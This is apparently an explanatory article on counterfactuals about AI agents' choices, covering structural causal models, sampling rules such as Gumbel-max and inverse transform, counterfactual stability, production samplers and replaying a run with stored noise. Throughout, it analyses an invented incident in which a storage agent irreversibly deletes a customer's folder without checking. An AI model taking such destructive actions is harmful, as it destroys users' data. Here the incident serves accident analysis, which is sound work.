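# Replayable AI policies and the determinacy of counterfactuals about an agent's own choices

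## Counterfactuals about an agent and its environment

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "the patient would have lived without the drug" or "the driver would have braked if the light had worked". Doctors, engineers and courts rely on counterfactuals to explain accidents and assign responsibility for them, although nobody can observe the alternative. The mathematical account of counterfactuals used below is largely the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

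AI agents, programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, are an unusual case for this account because the part that chooses is software. In principle, an agent's operator can store everything that went into a choice and rerun the choice with one thing changed, which no one can do with a driver. The question is whether rerunning the choice gives "what would the agent have done?" a definite answer, and how much such an answer helps explain a harm.

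### A deleted folder

In an invented case, a company runs an agent that keeps its storage within a quota. When the agent finds a large folder that seems unused, it can ask the owner, archive the folder or delete it. The agent deletes a customer's folder, and the customer loses the data. Investigators later find that the folder carried a warning not to remove anything without checking first. The agent should have seen the warning, but the software that assembles the agent's input had left it out.

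What a re-run of that night would involve depends on how such an agent arrives at an action. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, which produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the steps with a customer-support agent. The model receives a context, which is all the text supplied for that call: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and results of earlier steps. It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. In the paper's toy example, each action is a single token, and the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking for clarification and 0.019 for denying the request. A sampler uses these probabilities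 to draw one token, normally with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state. The program adds the token to the context and repeats the process.

An agent loop runs around this token loop. Software parses the finished text into an action, such as a file system command, executes it, adds the result to the agent's record and calls the model again. Changing one token can therefore cause the agent to delete a folder instead of archiving it.

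The only deliberate randomness comes from drawing each token. The model produces the same probabilities whenever the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the context and the decoding settings are the same and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal also include the state of the random number generator as an input, so they can write the model's output as a deterministic function of its inputs. Some agents skip the draw and always take the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise to store.

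### Two equations

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe each step of an agent with a pair of equations. Adapted to the storage case they read:

action = f_A(context, agent noise)

outcome = f_S(state, action, environment noise)

The function f_A combines the agent's policy, which maps a context to the probabilities of its actions, with the sampling rule, which turns probabilities and noise into a token. The agent noise, U_A, is the full series of random numbers the sampler uses to write one action. The function f_S represents everything outside the agent, including the file system, the backup service, other programs, and people who might notice in time. Its noise, U_S, covers whatever the description of the state leaves out, such as whether a backup finished that evening. Pona and colleagues put the prompt and the model's weights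 into a single state that enters both equations. The storage case requires separating context from state, because the warning existed in the world but was missing from what the agent received.

A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as consisting of the variables it explains, the noise variables it does not explain, a function for each explained variable that determines its value from its causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise.

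An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Putting the warning into the agent's context is an intervention because it sets the context to include the warning without changing the fault that dropped it or anything else that fault did that night. Redrawing all the noise after the intervention gives an interventional distribution, which describes how often an agent like this one deletes a folder like this one when the warning is present.

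A counterfactual concerns the one case that actually occurred, so it has to keep that case's noise. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, give Pearl's procedure in three steps, which they call abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what was observed.
2. Make the change.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the inferred noise.

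Observation often narrows the noise down without fixing it, and then the procedure returns a probability and not a single outcome.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through an artificial medical model that shows how much inferring the noise matters. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and under treatment exactly those patients survive. If doctors treat everyone, 25 percent live. That figure is the right estimate of survival under treatment for a patient about whom one knows nothing, but it is far too high for patients who went untreated and died. In this model, an untreated death is strong evidence that the patient had no resistance. Only about 2 percent of the patients in that group were resistant, and the treatment would have saved only those.

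### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

That calculation was possible because the model came with its equations. Investigators usually have only data, and even data from perfect experiments can leave a counterfactual open. In the standard example, which Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl, half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. Let a fair coin stand for everything about a patient that the model leaves unexplained, and compare two models:

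| Coin | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |
| Tails | dies | dies | dies | recovers |

Half the patients in each group of a trial recover, whichever model is true. But the treatment changes nobody's outcome in model A and everybody's in model B. Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. Under model A, the coin must have come up tails, so the patient would also have died without the treatment. Under model B, the coin must have come up heads, so the patient would have recovered without it.

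A larger trial would not help, because no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them, as Shpitser and Pearl observe in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the point by showing that the question joins two worlds, one with the treatment and one without, while an interventional distribution describes one world at a time.

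Models A and B are the ends of a continuous range. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, sort cases by how the outcome responds to the cause. The patients fall into four kinds: those who recover regardless, those who die regardless, those who recover only if treated and those who recover only if untreated. Because the recovery rate is one half both with and without treatment, the experiments fix the four shares except for one free number, λ, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The patients who recover regardless and those who die regardless each make up a share λ, and the two kinds that respond to treatment each make up 1/2 − λ. Changing the treatment would therefore flip the outcome for a share 1 − 2λ of the patients, which can be anywhere from none of them to all of them.

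The same problem can arise when a treatment does have an average effect. Vlontzos and colleagues construct two models in which a risk factor raises the rate of a disease from one third to two thirds. For a person who has the disease and was never exposed, the probability that exposure would have prevented it is one half in one model and zero in the other.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model (all but a set of measure zero), the complete set of interventional distributions does not determine all the counterfactuals. One exception is a noiseless mechanism in which the effect copies the cause. Their theorem limits what anyone can infer from data, but they add in a footnote that a person who has the mechanisms themselves can compute or simulate any causal answer directly. They mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where this may be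 feasible, and a stored AI policy looks like another candidate.

### Determinate and identifiable

Determinacy and identifiability are easy to confuse. A counterfactual is determinate if it has one correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. It is identifiable if the available data and assumptions are enough to compute that answer. Shpitser and Pearl define a quantity as identifiable from given information if that information yields a unique value for it in every model of the class under study. Two models that match on the information but give different values for the quantity are therefore enough to prove that it is not identifiable. Models A and B are such a pair, although within each model it is determinate what would have happened to the dead patient without the treatment.

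Some counterfactuals pass the test. Shpitser and Pearl note that when a treatment has two values, simple algebra gives the rate at which treated patients would have recovered without treatment. In the coin example, the algebra cannot give that rate for patients selected by their outcome as well as their treatment. This limit matters after an accident because the outcome is then always part of what we know.

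Statisticians have disagreed about whether counterfactuals about real patients have definite answers. Philip Dawid objected that the counterfactual approach is fatalistic because it treats each person as having a fixed response to a treatment they never received. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that the noise term must include every condition, before and after treatment, that could affect the reaction, and that deterministic laws of nature would then lead one to expect a fixed response. He allowed that quantum phenomena might be an exception. He also proposed giving the same people aspirin for several headaches to see whether those it helped once are more likely to benefit again. This test works only if each person stays the same between headaches.

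Much of this dispute does not apply to an agent's policy. A stored program stays the same between runs. Its noise comes from a deterministic algorithm, and an engineer can look up the function that turns the noise into a token. So f_A can describe what the machine executes, whereas f_S is a hypothesis about the world.

The function needs to be on record, not just the probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that different sampling rules can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactual texts. This is the same ambiguity as between models A and B, but inside the agent. Chatzi and colleagues remove it by building a specific rule into the sampler. Their rule, called Gumbel-max, adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the largest total.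 If the rule and the random numbers are both known, they determine the counterfactual text.

### The choice as consequent and as antecedent

The question "Did the customer lose the data because the warning was missing?" contains two counterfactuals. The first is whether the agent would still have deleted the folder if the warning had been in the context. The agent's choice is the consequent here, and working it out requires f_A and U_A for that step. The second is whether the customer would still have the data if the agent had archived the folder. In this case the choice is the antecedent, and the unknown is how the environment would have responded. Answering it requires f_S and U_S, and even a perfect copy of the agent's weights would not help.

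In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) built a system in which a language-model agent configures a mobile network from an operator's written request. The operator afterwards wants to know what would have happened with a different request. The system generated the agent's noise itself, so it can replay the agent with the new request and the old noise. It has no such record for the network, so it has to estimate the network's noise from the observed result, using a simulator that only approximates the real network. *Look Back* (2026), which concerns learned models of an agent's environment, has the same limit. Its method changes the action and holds the environment's noise fixed, but observation generally leaves that noise uncertain.

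Re-running an agent shows what it would have done only if the re-run uses the same noise as the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also treats an agent's run as a structural causal model, but it changes one step and then repeatedly resamples all the agent's later choices. The resulting distribution is good evidence of how much the outcome depends on that step, but it does not determine what would have happened on the night in question. If some re-runs with the warning end in a deletion and others in a message to the owner, the investigators still do not know which would have happened in the customer's case.

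The thesis to be tested is that stored weights and stored noise make "what would the agent have done?" answerable by re-running the agent, while the answer to "what would have followed?" depends on the world. This draws a little too sharp a contrast, because some environments are software too. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) studies software-engineering agents in environments that the experimenter can restore to an earlier state and run forward with a different action. The method requires reliable restoration and a known level of replay noise. A test server may meet these conditions, but a live storage system serving customers probably does not.

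The agent loop causes a further difficulty because each action after the first depends on a context that includes the environment's response to the previous action. Suppose the re-run shows that, with the warning in place, the agent would have asked the owner. The next item in its context would have been the owner's answer, but the owner never wrote one. The replay can continue only if someone supplies that answer, because the agent's stored weights and noise do not contain it.

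## How a sampling rule turns noise into a choice

Suppose, for simplicity, that each action is a single token and that on the night of the incident the agent's probabilities were 0.2 for asking the owner, 0.3 for archiving the folder and 0.5 for deleting it. The agent deleted the folder. With the warning in the context, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These probabilities alone do not determine what the agent would have done with the warning, because that also depends on the sampling rule.

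### Two rules with the same probabilities

The inverse-transform rule needs one random number u, uniform between 0 and 1. It lays the token probabilities end to end in some order and takes the token on whose stretch u falls. With the tokens numbered in that order,

choice = the smallest i for which p_1 + p_2 + … + p_i > u

Each stretch is as long as its token's probability, so the rule picks every token as often as it should, whatever the order.

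The Gumbel-max rule needs a separate random number for every token. For token i, it takes a uniform number u_i and computes g_i = −log(−log u_i), which has a standard Gumbel distribution. Then

choice = the i for which log p_i + g_i is largest

This rule chooses each token i with the right probability, p_i. The quantity E_i = −log u_i has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time in minutes for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Since g_i = −log E_i, the sum log p_i + g_i equals log(p_i / E_i), so the token with the largest sum is the one with the smallest E_i / p_i. The rule is therefore equivalent to a race in which token i finishes at time E_i / p_i and the first to finish is chosen. The density of token i finishing at time t is p_i e^(−p_i t), and each other token j has not finished by then with probability e^(−p_j t). Because the probabilities add up to one,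 the product of these terms is p_i e^(−t), and integrating over all t gives p_i. If the tokens have weights that do not add up to one, the same calculation shows that each token's probability of being chosen is its weight divided by the total.

The two rules therefore produce the same statistics, and they come apart only when someone holds the random numbers fixed and changes the probabilities.

### The incident with one uniform number

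Under the inverse-transform rule with the order ask, archive, delete, the agent without the warning asks if u is between 0 and 0.2, archives if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and deletes if it is between 0.5 and 1. The agent deleted, so u was between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. With the warning, the agent would ask if u were between 0 and 0.4, archive between 0.4 and 0.7, and delete between 0.7 and 1. Given that it deleted without the warning, it would therefore have archived with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and deleted with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The probability that it would have asked is zero, even though the warning raises the overall probability of asking from 0.2 to 0.4.

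If the order is instead ask, delete, archive, deleting occupies 0.2 to 0.7 without the warning and 0.4 to 0.7 with it, because the warning expands asking to cover 0 to 0.4. Given that the agent deleted, u was between 0.2 and 0.7. With the warning, values in that range below 0.4 lead to asking and the rest still lead to deleting, so the probabilities are 0.4 for asking, 0.6 for deleting and zero for archiving.

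These are probabilities only because u is unknown. Suppose the operator stored u and its value was 0.62. Without the warning, both versions of the program delete the folder. With the warning, the version that lists archiving second would have archived the folder, while the one that lists deleting second would still have deleted it.

All six possible orders give deleting a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to archiving if archiving lies between the other two actions, and otherwise to asking. But the 0.6 holds only if the order stays the same when the probabilities change. Suppose the code first sorts the actions from most to least probable and puts archiving ahead of deleting in a tie. Without the warning, deleting comes first and occupies 0 to 0.5. With the warning, asking occupies 0 to 0.4, archiving 0.4 to 0.7 and deleting 0.7 to 1. None of the values of u that led to the deletion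 would then have led to it with the warning. They would have led to asking with probability 0.8 and archiving with probability 0.2.

### Counterfactual stability

The dependence on order was a problem for Oberst and Sontag (2019), who wanted to identify individual patients who would have fared differently under another treatment policy. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* gives an example in which an outcome has four categories with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The observed outcome is category 2, and an intervention would change the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With inverse transform sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual outcome is certain to be category 3, but if categories 3 and 4 are swapped in the order, it is certain to be category 4. The answer of 3 is also odd because the intervention makes category 3 less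 likely and leaves category 2 as likely as before.

Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such answers. Let p be the probabilities in the actual case and p′ the probabilities after the change, and suppose the observed outcome was i. The condition requires that the counterfactual outcome cannot be another outcome j if

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j

In other words, the outcome can switch only to one whose probability the change multiplied by a larger factor.

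The Gumbel-max rule satisfies this condition. If the rule chose i in the actual case, then log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j. If it would have chosen j after the change, with the same noise, then log p′_j + g_j > log p′_i + g_i. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and gives p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i. So the rule can switch from i to j only if the change multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

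Oberst and Sontag also prove that when there are only two outcomes, stability implies an older assumption called monotonicity, which says that a change that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case where it would otherwise have occurred. Monotonicity is enough to identify the counterfactual. Stability would rule out model B of the coin example but not model A. Since both models fit the same experiments, data cannot test either assumption.

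### The incident with Gumbel noise

The warning multiplies the probability of asking by 2, of archiving by 1 and of deleting by 0.6. With stability, these factors give most of the Gumbel-max answer:

1. Deleting has the smallest factor, so no noise that led to another action without the warning can lead to deleting with it. The rule deletes on 0.3 of all noise draws with the warning, and all of these belong to the 0.5 on which it deletes without the warning. The probability that the agent would still have deleted is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.
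2. With the warning, the rule archives on 0.3 of all draws. Asking has the largest factor, so none of these draws led to asking without the warning. Some led to archiving both times. For that, asking's E must be more than 4/3 of archiving's E (0.4 / 0.3, the stricter of the two races), and deleting's E must be more than 5/3 of it (0.5 / 0.3). This is the same as archiving winning a single race with weights of 4/3 for asking, 1 for archiving and 5/3 for deleting, which has probability 1/4. The remaining 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 led to deleting without the warning, so archiving gets 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.
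3. Asking gets the remaining 0.3.

A stored draw again gives a single answer. Let the Gumbel numbers be 0.5 for asking, −0.2 for archiving and 0.1 for deleting. Without the warning, the sums are −1.11, −1.40 and −0.59, and the agent deletes. With the warning, the sums are −0.42, −1.40 and −1.10, and the agent asks.

| How the agent's choice with the warning is computed | Delete | Archive | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
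| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Inverse transform (ask, archive, delete), same noise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inverse transform (ask, delete, archive), same noise | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Either rule, fresh noise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Fresh noise gives deletion half the probability it has in the other rows, because resampling discards the evidence that the night's noise favoured deletion. The figures are consistent. Without the warning, half of all draws lead to deletion. With the warning, a fraction 0.6 of those draws still do and no others do, so the overall probability is 0.3.

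In all three rows with the same noise, the agent would not have deleted the folder, but what it would have done instead differs. The difference matters because archiving would have kept the data, whereas the result of asking the owner would have depended on the reply.

### Objections to stability

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that stability needs to be supplemented with domain knowledge, and that it can allow the kind of answer it seems designed to rule out. In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, so the counterfactual outcome under treatment should be "better" or "best". But stability allows "bad", because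 treatment leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged and multiplies that of "better" by two thirds. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the race calculation used for the incident gives "bad" a probability of about 6 percent. Inverse transform in the order bad, better, best gives it zero. Inverse transform can therefore be the better model when outcomes have a natural order, although its dependence on order looked like a defect.

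Haugh and Singal also object that researchers who adopt stability usually go on to adopt Gumbel-max, although other mechanisms are stable too. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any others existed until Haugh and Singal showed that they do. Haugh and Singal prefer to search over every mechanism that fits the known probabilities and report the lowest and highest answers. They apply this method to the case of a breast cancer patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her.

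If we know only the probabilities, the chance that the agent would still have deleted can be anything from 0 to 0.6, because the draws that delete without the warning and those that delete with it may overlap completely or not at all. Requiring stability fixes this chance at 0.6, the top of the range. The chance of archiving can still be anything from 0 to 0.4, and asking has the remaining probability. The two inverse-transform orders in the table give 0 and 0.4 for archiving, and both satisfy stability for these probabilities. So the figure of 0.1 for archiving comes from the Gumbel noise itself, and someone who accepts stability could still reject that figure.

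### The argument from models of choice

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how a given text would have read if someone had altered the model that wrote it, so they had to choose a sampling mechanism. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, they base their choice of Gumbel noise on two classic theories of how people choose. In psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone used normally distributed disturbances. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom requires, roughly, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The softmax formula that language models use satisfies this axiom.

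Ravfogel and colleagues connect the two theories with a theorem they derive from a 1977 result by John Yellott. Suppose a sampler chooses among more than two tokens by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score and picking the highest total. The resulting probabilities match the softmax only if the noise is Gumbel noise. Gumbel-max is therefore the only candidate within Thurstone's family of models.

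The theorem is sound, but its result depends largely on the assumption that the sampler belongs to Thurstone's family, which excludes the inverse-transform rule. Ravfogel and colleagues call their defence of this assumption an appeal to precedent, and they accept that other stable mechanisms exist. They object to inverse transform because its counterfactuals depend on an arbitrary numbering of the tokens. That is a good reason not to choose it when modelling an unknown process, but neither this objection nor the precedents from human choice are evidence about which rule a particular server used on a given run.

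These arguments matter more for the environment, whose mechanism nobody wrote, than for a sampler whose source code is available. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which studies how to divide responsibility among several agents, applies Gumbel-max equations to both.

### Samplers in production code

The default sampler in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, draws one exponentially distributed number per token, divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the largest result. The token with the largest p_i / E_i also has the smallest E_i / p_i, so this is the race described above and therefore Gumbel-max, although the code contains no mention of Gumbel noise. The programmers chose this method for efficiency rather than for any causal purpose. According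 to a comment in the code, the more obvious library function would make the processor and the graphics chip wait for each other.

Before the draw, vLLM removes forbidden tokens, applies repetition penalties and divides the scores by the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. It then applies filters such as top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These steps involve no randomness, so they belong to the policy, and a re-run has to repeat them on the changed input. By default, vLLM returns log probabilities from before the penalties and temperature are applied, so an investigator cannot read the sampler's probabilities directly off the log.

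Filters also weaken the link between the Gumbel-max rule and stability, as Chatzi and colleagues note. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a top-2 filter drops C, and the sampler picks B. A change in the context then moves the probabilities to 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, so the filter drops B instead. The sampler can now switch to A, even though the model's probability for A fell and that for B rose. The rule is still stable with respect to the filtered probabilities, but no longer with respect to the model's own.

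vLLM can also use a different sampler for top-k and top-p, from a library called FlashInfer, if the operator switches it on. This one works by rejection. In its simplest form, a rejection sampler proposes a token, checks whether the token passes the filter and tries again if it does not. The code describes its results as only "statistically equivalent" to those of the default sampler, which is a promise about probabilities and not about counterfactuals.

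A version of the incident shows why. Suppose a rejection sampler makes its proposals by inverse transform, with the actions ordered ask, archive, delete. It uses a top-2 filter and the stored random numbers 0.1 and 0.8. Without the warning, the sampler uses 0.1 to propose asking, which the filter rejects, and then 0.8 to propose deleting, which the filter accepts. With the warning, asking is the most probable action, so the sampler accepts the first proposal and never uses 0.8.

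The FlashInfer sampler cannot give each request its own random number generator, so when any request in a batch has its own seed, vLLM uses the default sampler for the whole batch. On a server with FlashInfer switched on, the rule that selects one customer's token can therefore depend on whether another customer's request in the same batch included a seed. vLLM also contains a third sampler for AMD chips, but a flag in the code currently disables it.

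SGLang, another open-source serving program, uses Gumbel noise explicitly in its deterministic mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, its sampler adds Gumbel noise computed from a seeded hash, a function that scrambles its inputs into random-looking numbers. The same inputs and seed always give the same token. If a counterfactual changed the prompt, the noise would stay the same if it were computed from only the seed and the token's position, but not if the hash also used the prompt's text.

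Inverse transform is still in use, and *FlashSampling* (2026) describes it as a typical way to sample on a graphics chip. The sampler computes the probabilities, draws one uniform number, then adds up the probabilities in vocabulary order and chooses the first token at which the running total exceeds that number. The paper's own method uses Gumbel noise to avoid writing all the scores to memory. Its main program splits the vocabulary into tiles, finds the token with the highest noisy score in each tile and chooses the highest-scoring of these, which is exactly the ordinary Gumbel-max choice.

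*FlashSampling* also describes a variant that first finds a winner within each group of tokens and then chooses between the groups with separate Gumbel noise. The probabilities are again exact, but the counterfactuals change, so knowing that a server uses Gumbel noise is not quite enough to determine them. Suppose archiving and deleting are in one group and asking is in another. The warning lowers the first group's probability from 0.8 to 0.6, so a draw that chose this group still does so with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Within the group, deleting's share falls from 0.625 to 0.5, so a draw that chose deleting still does so with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. For a draw that originally chose deleting, the counterfactual probabilities are therefore 0.6 for deleting, 0.15 for archiving and 0.25 for asking, compared with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 under the ordinary rule.

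### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, which vLLM implements, speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the main model then checks. In the standard version, the sampler accepts a proposed token with probability p / q, or always if p is larger than q, where p is the probability the main model gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gives it. If the sampler rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives more probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. Acceptance contributes the smaller of p and q to a token's final probability, and replacement contributes any excess of p over q. These add up to p, so the draft model does not affect the final probabilities.

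Using a draft model affects the counterfactual. Suppose the draft model gives asking, archiving and deleting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 whether or not the warning is there. On the night of the incident, the main model gave the same probabilities, so the sampler was certain to accept the draft, which was to delete. With the warning and the same noise, the draft is still to delete, but the main model now gives deleting only 0.3, so the sampler accepts with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If it rejects the draft, it chooses asking, the only action to which the main model gives more probability than the draft model does. The counterfactual probabilities are therefore 0.4 for asking, zero for archiving and 0.6 for deleting.

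If the draft model instead moved to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 along with the main model, the sampler would accept every draft, and the answer would depend on the draft model's sampling rule. The noise for one token includes the random numbers used to draw the draft, check it and draw any replacement. Re-running the agent also requires the draft model's weights, although that model does not affect how often the agent deletes folders.

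### Watermarks with a secret key

An operator can mark a model's text for later recognition by replacing the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. A common design uses these numbers in the Gumbel-max rule. The text looks ordinary to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text's tokens tend to have high ones.

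With an ordinary sampler, keeping the generator's state also keeps the noise for a given token. Here, keeping the key doesn't always keep the noise. Suppose the random numbers depend on the key and the last four tokens, and the warning appears well before the agent writes its action. The last four tokens are the same with and without the warning, so the same key gives the same numbers for the first token of the action. If the warning comes immediately before the action, the same key gives new numbers. Wherever the warning is, the numbers change soon after the new text starts to differ from the old.

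Fixing the key instead of the noise also removes the stability guarantee. Suppose an edit to the last few tokens leaves all three probabilities unchanged. With fixed Gumbel noise, the agent must make the same choice. With a fixed key, the edit changes the numbers used for sampling, and the agent may archive the folder instead of deleting it. Someone without the key could say only that the agent would delete the folder with probability 0.5 in the edited run, the same as under fresh sampling.

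In a structural causal model, nothing else in the model determines the noise. The watermark's key is noise in this sense, but its numbers are not, because they depend on the text. An investigator who wants to know what this program would have done with a different context should therefore keep the key and recompute the numbers. Keeping the old numbers would override part of the program as well as change its input, so the result would describe a different sampler from the one that ran.

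## Regenerating a response with the same noise

So far, each action in the incident has been a single token. A real response can run to hundreds of tokens, and changing any one changes the context for every later choice. Finding out how the rest would have read requires rerunning the model from just after the changed token, with the same random numbers for each later choice as in the original run.

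### The algorithm

Chatzi and colleagues do this with a short algorithm. During the original run, the program saves the state of its random number generator before each token. The algorithm takes these saved states, the original text, and a change, which consists of a position i and the text to put there. It then works through the response:

1. Before position i, copy the original tokens.
2. At position i, insert the replacement.
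3. At the next position, load the generator state saved for it and regenerate the Gumbel numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Run the model on the changed text so far to get new probabilities.
5. Add the Gumbel numbers to the new log probabilities and append the token with the largest sum. Unless that token marks the end of the response, return to step 3.

None of these steps involves a fresh random draw, so the same inputs always give the same text.

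Saving the generator's states takes far less memory than saving the noise. A 500-token response from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 uses 50 million Gumbel numbers, but the generator can reproduce them all from its states. Chatzi and colleagues report that a state in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, takes up 16 integers, so saving one state per token takes only 8,000 integers for the whole response.

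Restarting the generator from its original seed can fail when the changed input has a different number of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented answer: "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." To find out what would have followed if "blue" had been "purple", an experimenter gives the model the question and the answer up to and including "purple", so the model starts writing in the middle of the answer. A restarted generator would give the next word the random numbers originally used to choose "My", and all the later words would get the wrong numbers too. Loading the state saved for each position avoids this.

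In the storage incident, investigators change the prompt, so there is no earlier part of the response to copy and the replay starts at the first token. If the server seeded a new generator for that response, the seed alone is enough to regenerate the noise. The saved states matter when the change comes partway through the response, for example if investigators want to know what the agent would have done had it not written "this folder looks unused" in its reasoning.

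### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, for a short fantasy story about a captain. In the story, Captain Lyra searches for years for the Golden Isle, but it fades away when she touches its treasure, and she realises that she has lost her crew and her family. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. The new story diverged after a few words when the model used fresh noise, but with the original noise the next sentence and the start of the one after it were identical. Then the model wrote "she" where it had written "Lyra", and the story ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love.

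Another small edit, deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, left the story the same until its last few words, but replacing "sea" with "blue" turned the sad ending into a happy one. Since the noise was the same, the edit must have caused the difference. But each story used only one draw of the noise, so the experiment does not show that this replacement makes happy endings more common. Similarly, if changing a harmless word in the agent's prompt leads it to archive folders in the replay instead of deleting them, that word made the difference that night, but it may have no effect on how often the agent deletes folders.

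A larger test used Llama 3 and another small model, Ministral-8B-Instruct. Chatzi and colleagues collected answers to 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations and made two versions of each answer, one with a token replaced in the first half and the other with a token replaced in the second half. Each new token was plausible at that point under the model's probabilities. The model then regenerated everything after the change, once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. The researchers compared each result with the original answer by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length.

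On average over the 4,000 changes, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original. This was true for both models, and with top-k and top-p filters, even though the filters remove the guarantee of stability. But edit distance is a poor measure of how much an agent's actions differ, because replacing "archive" with "delete" counts as a tiny change.

In an appendix, Chatzi and colleagues repeat the test on Llama 3 with the inverse-transform rule, which lacks counterfactual stability. Reusing the noise again made the texts more similar, but less so than with Gumbel-max. In the incident, Gumbel-max makes the same choice with and without the warning on 75 percent of noise draws (20 percent asking, 25 percent archiving and 30 percent deleting). Inverse transform does so on 60 or 80 percent, depending on the order of the actions. A good order is easy to find for three actions, but an arbitrary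 order of 100,000 tokens will often put tokens in unhelpful places. The correct replay uses whichever rule the server used, even if another rule would produce a more similar text.

In the last experiment, Chatzi and colleagues tested both models for bias by having them invent census records listing each person's age, sex, race, occupation, income and other details in a fixed order. They kept 114 people from Llama 3 and 158 from Ministral, changed a person's sex or race, and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. With Llama 3, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this. Ministral would have given Asian Americans less education if they had belonged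 to another race.

Enough re-runs with fresh noise would give the same average change in income, because the noise behind a person's income is independent of the sex that the model generated earlier. The original noise is needed only to count how many of these people would have earned more or less, and that count depends on the sampling rule as well as the model.

### Inferring noise that nobody recorded

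If the operator kept the text but not the generator states, investigators have to infer the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues do so with a method called hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, the method starts from the model's probabilities and the token it chose, and draws Gumbel numbers that would have led to that choice:

1. Draw the winning sum (the chosen token's log probability plus its noise) from a standard Gumbel distribution. The largest sum has this distribution whichever token wins.
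2. For every other token, draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log probability and cut off at the winning sum, so that the token loses.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its sum to get its noise.

In the incident, adding the warning raises the sum for asking by log 2, or 0.69, leaves archiving unchanged and lowers deleting by 0.51. Suppose the first draw gives sums of −0.9 for asking, −1.5 for archiving and 0.4 for deleting. With the warning, these become −0.21, −1.5 and −0.11, and the agent still deletes. A second draw gives −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2, which become 0.19, −1.0 and −0.71, and the agent asks. Both draws are consistent with what happened. Repeating this over many such draws would give the Gumbel-max probabilities from the earlier table, whereas the recorded noise would give a single answer.

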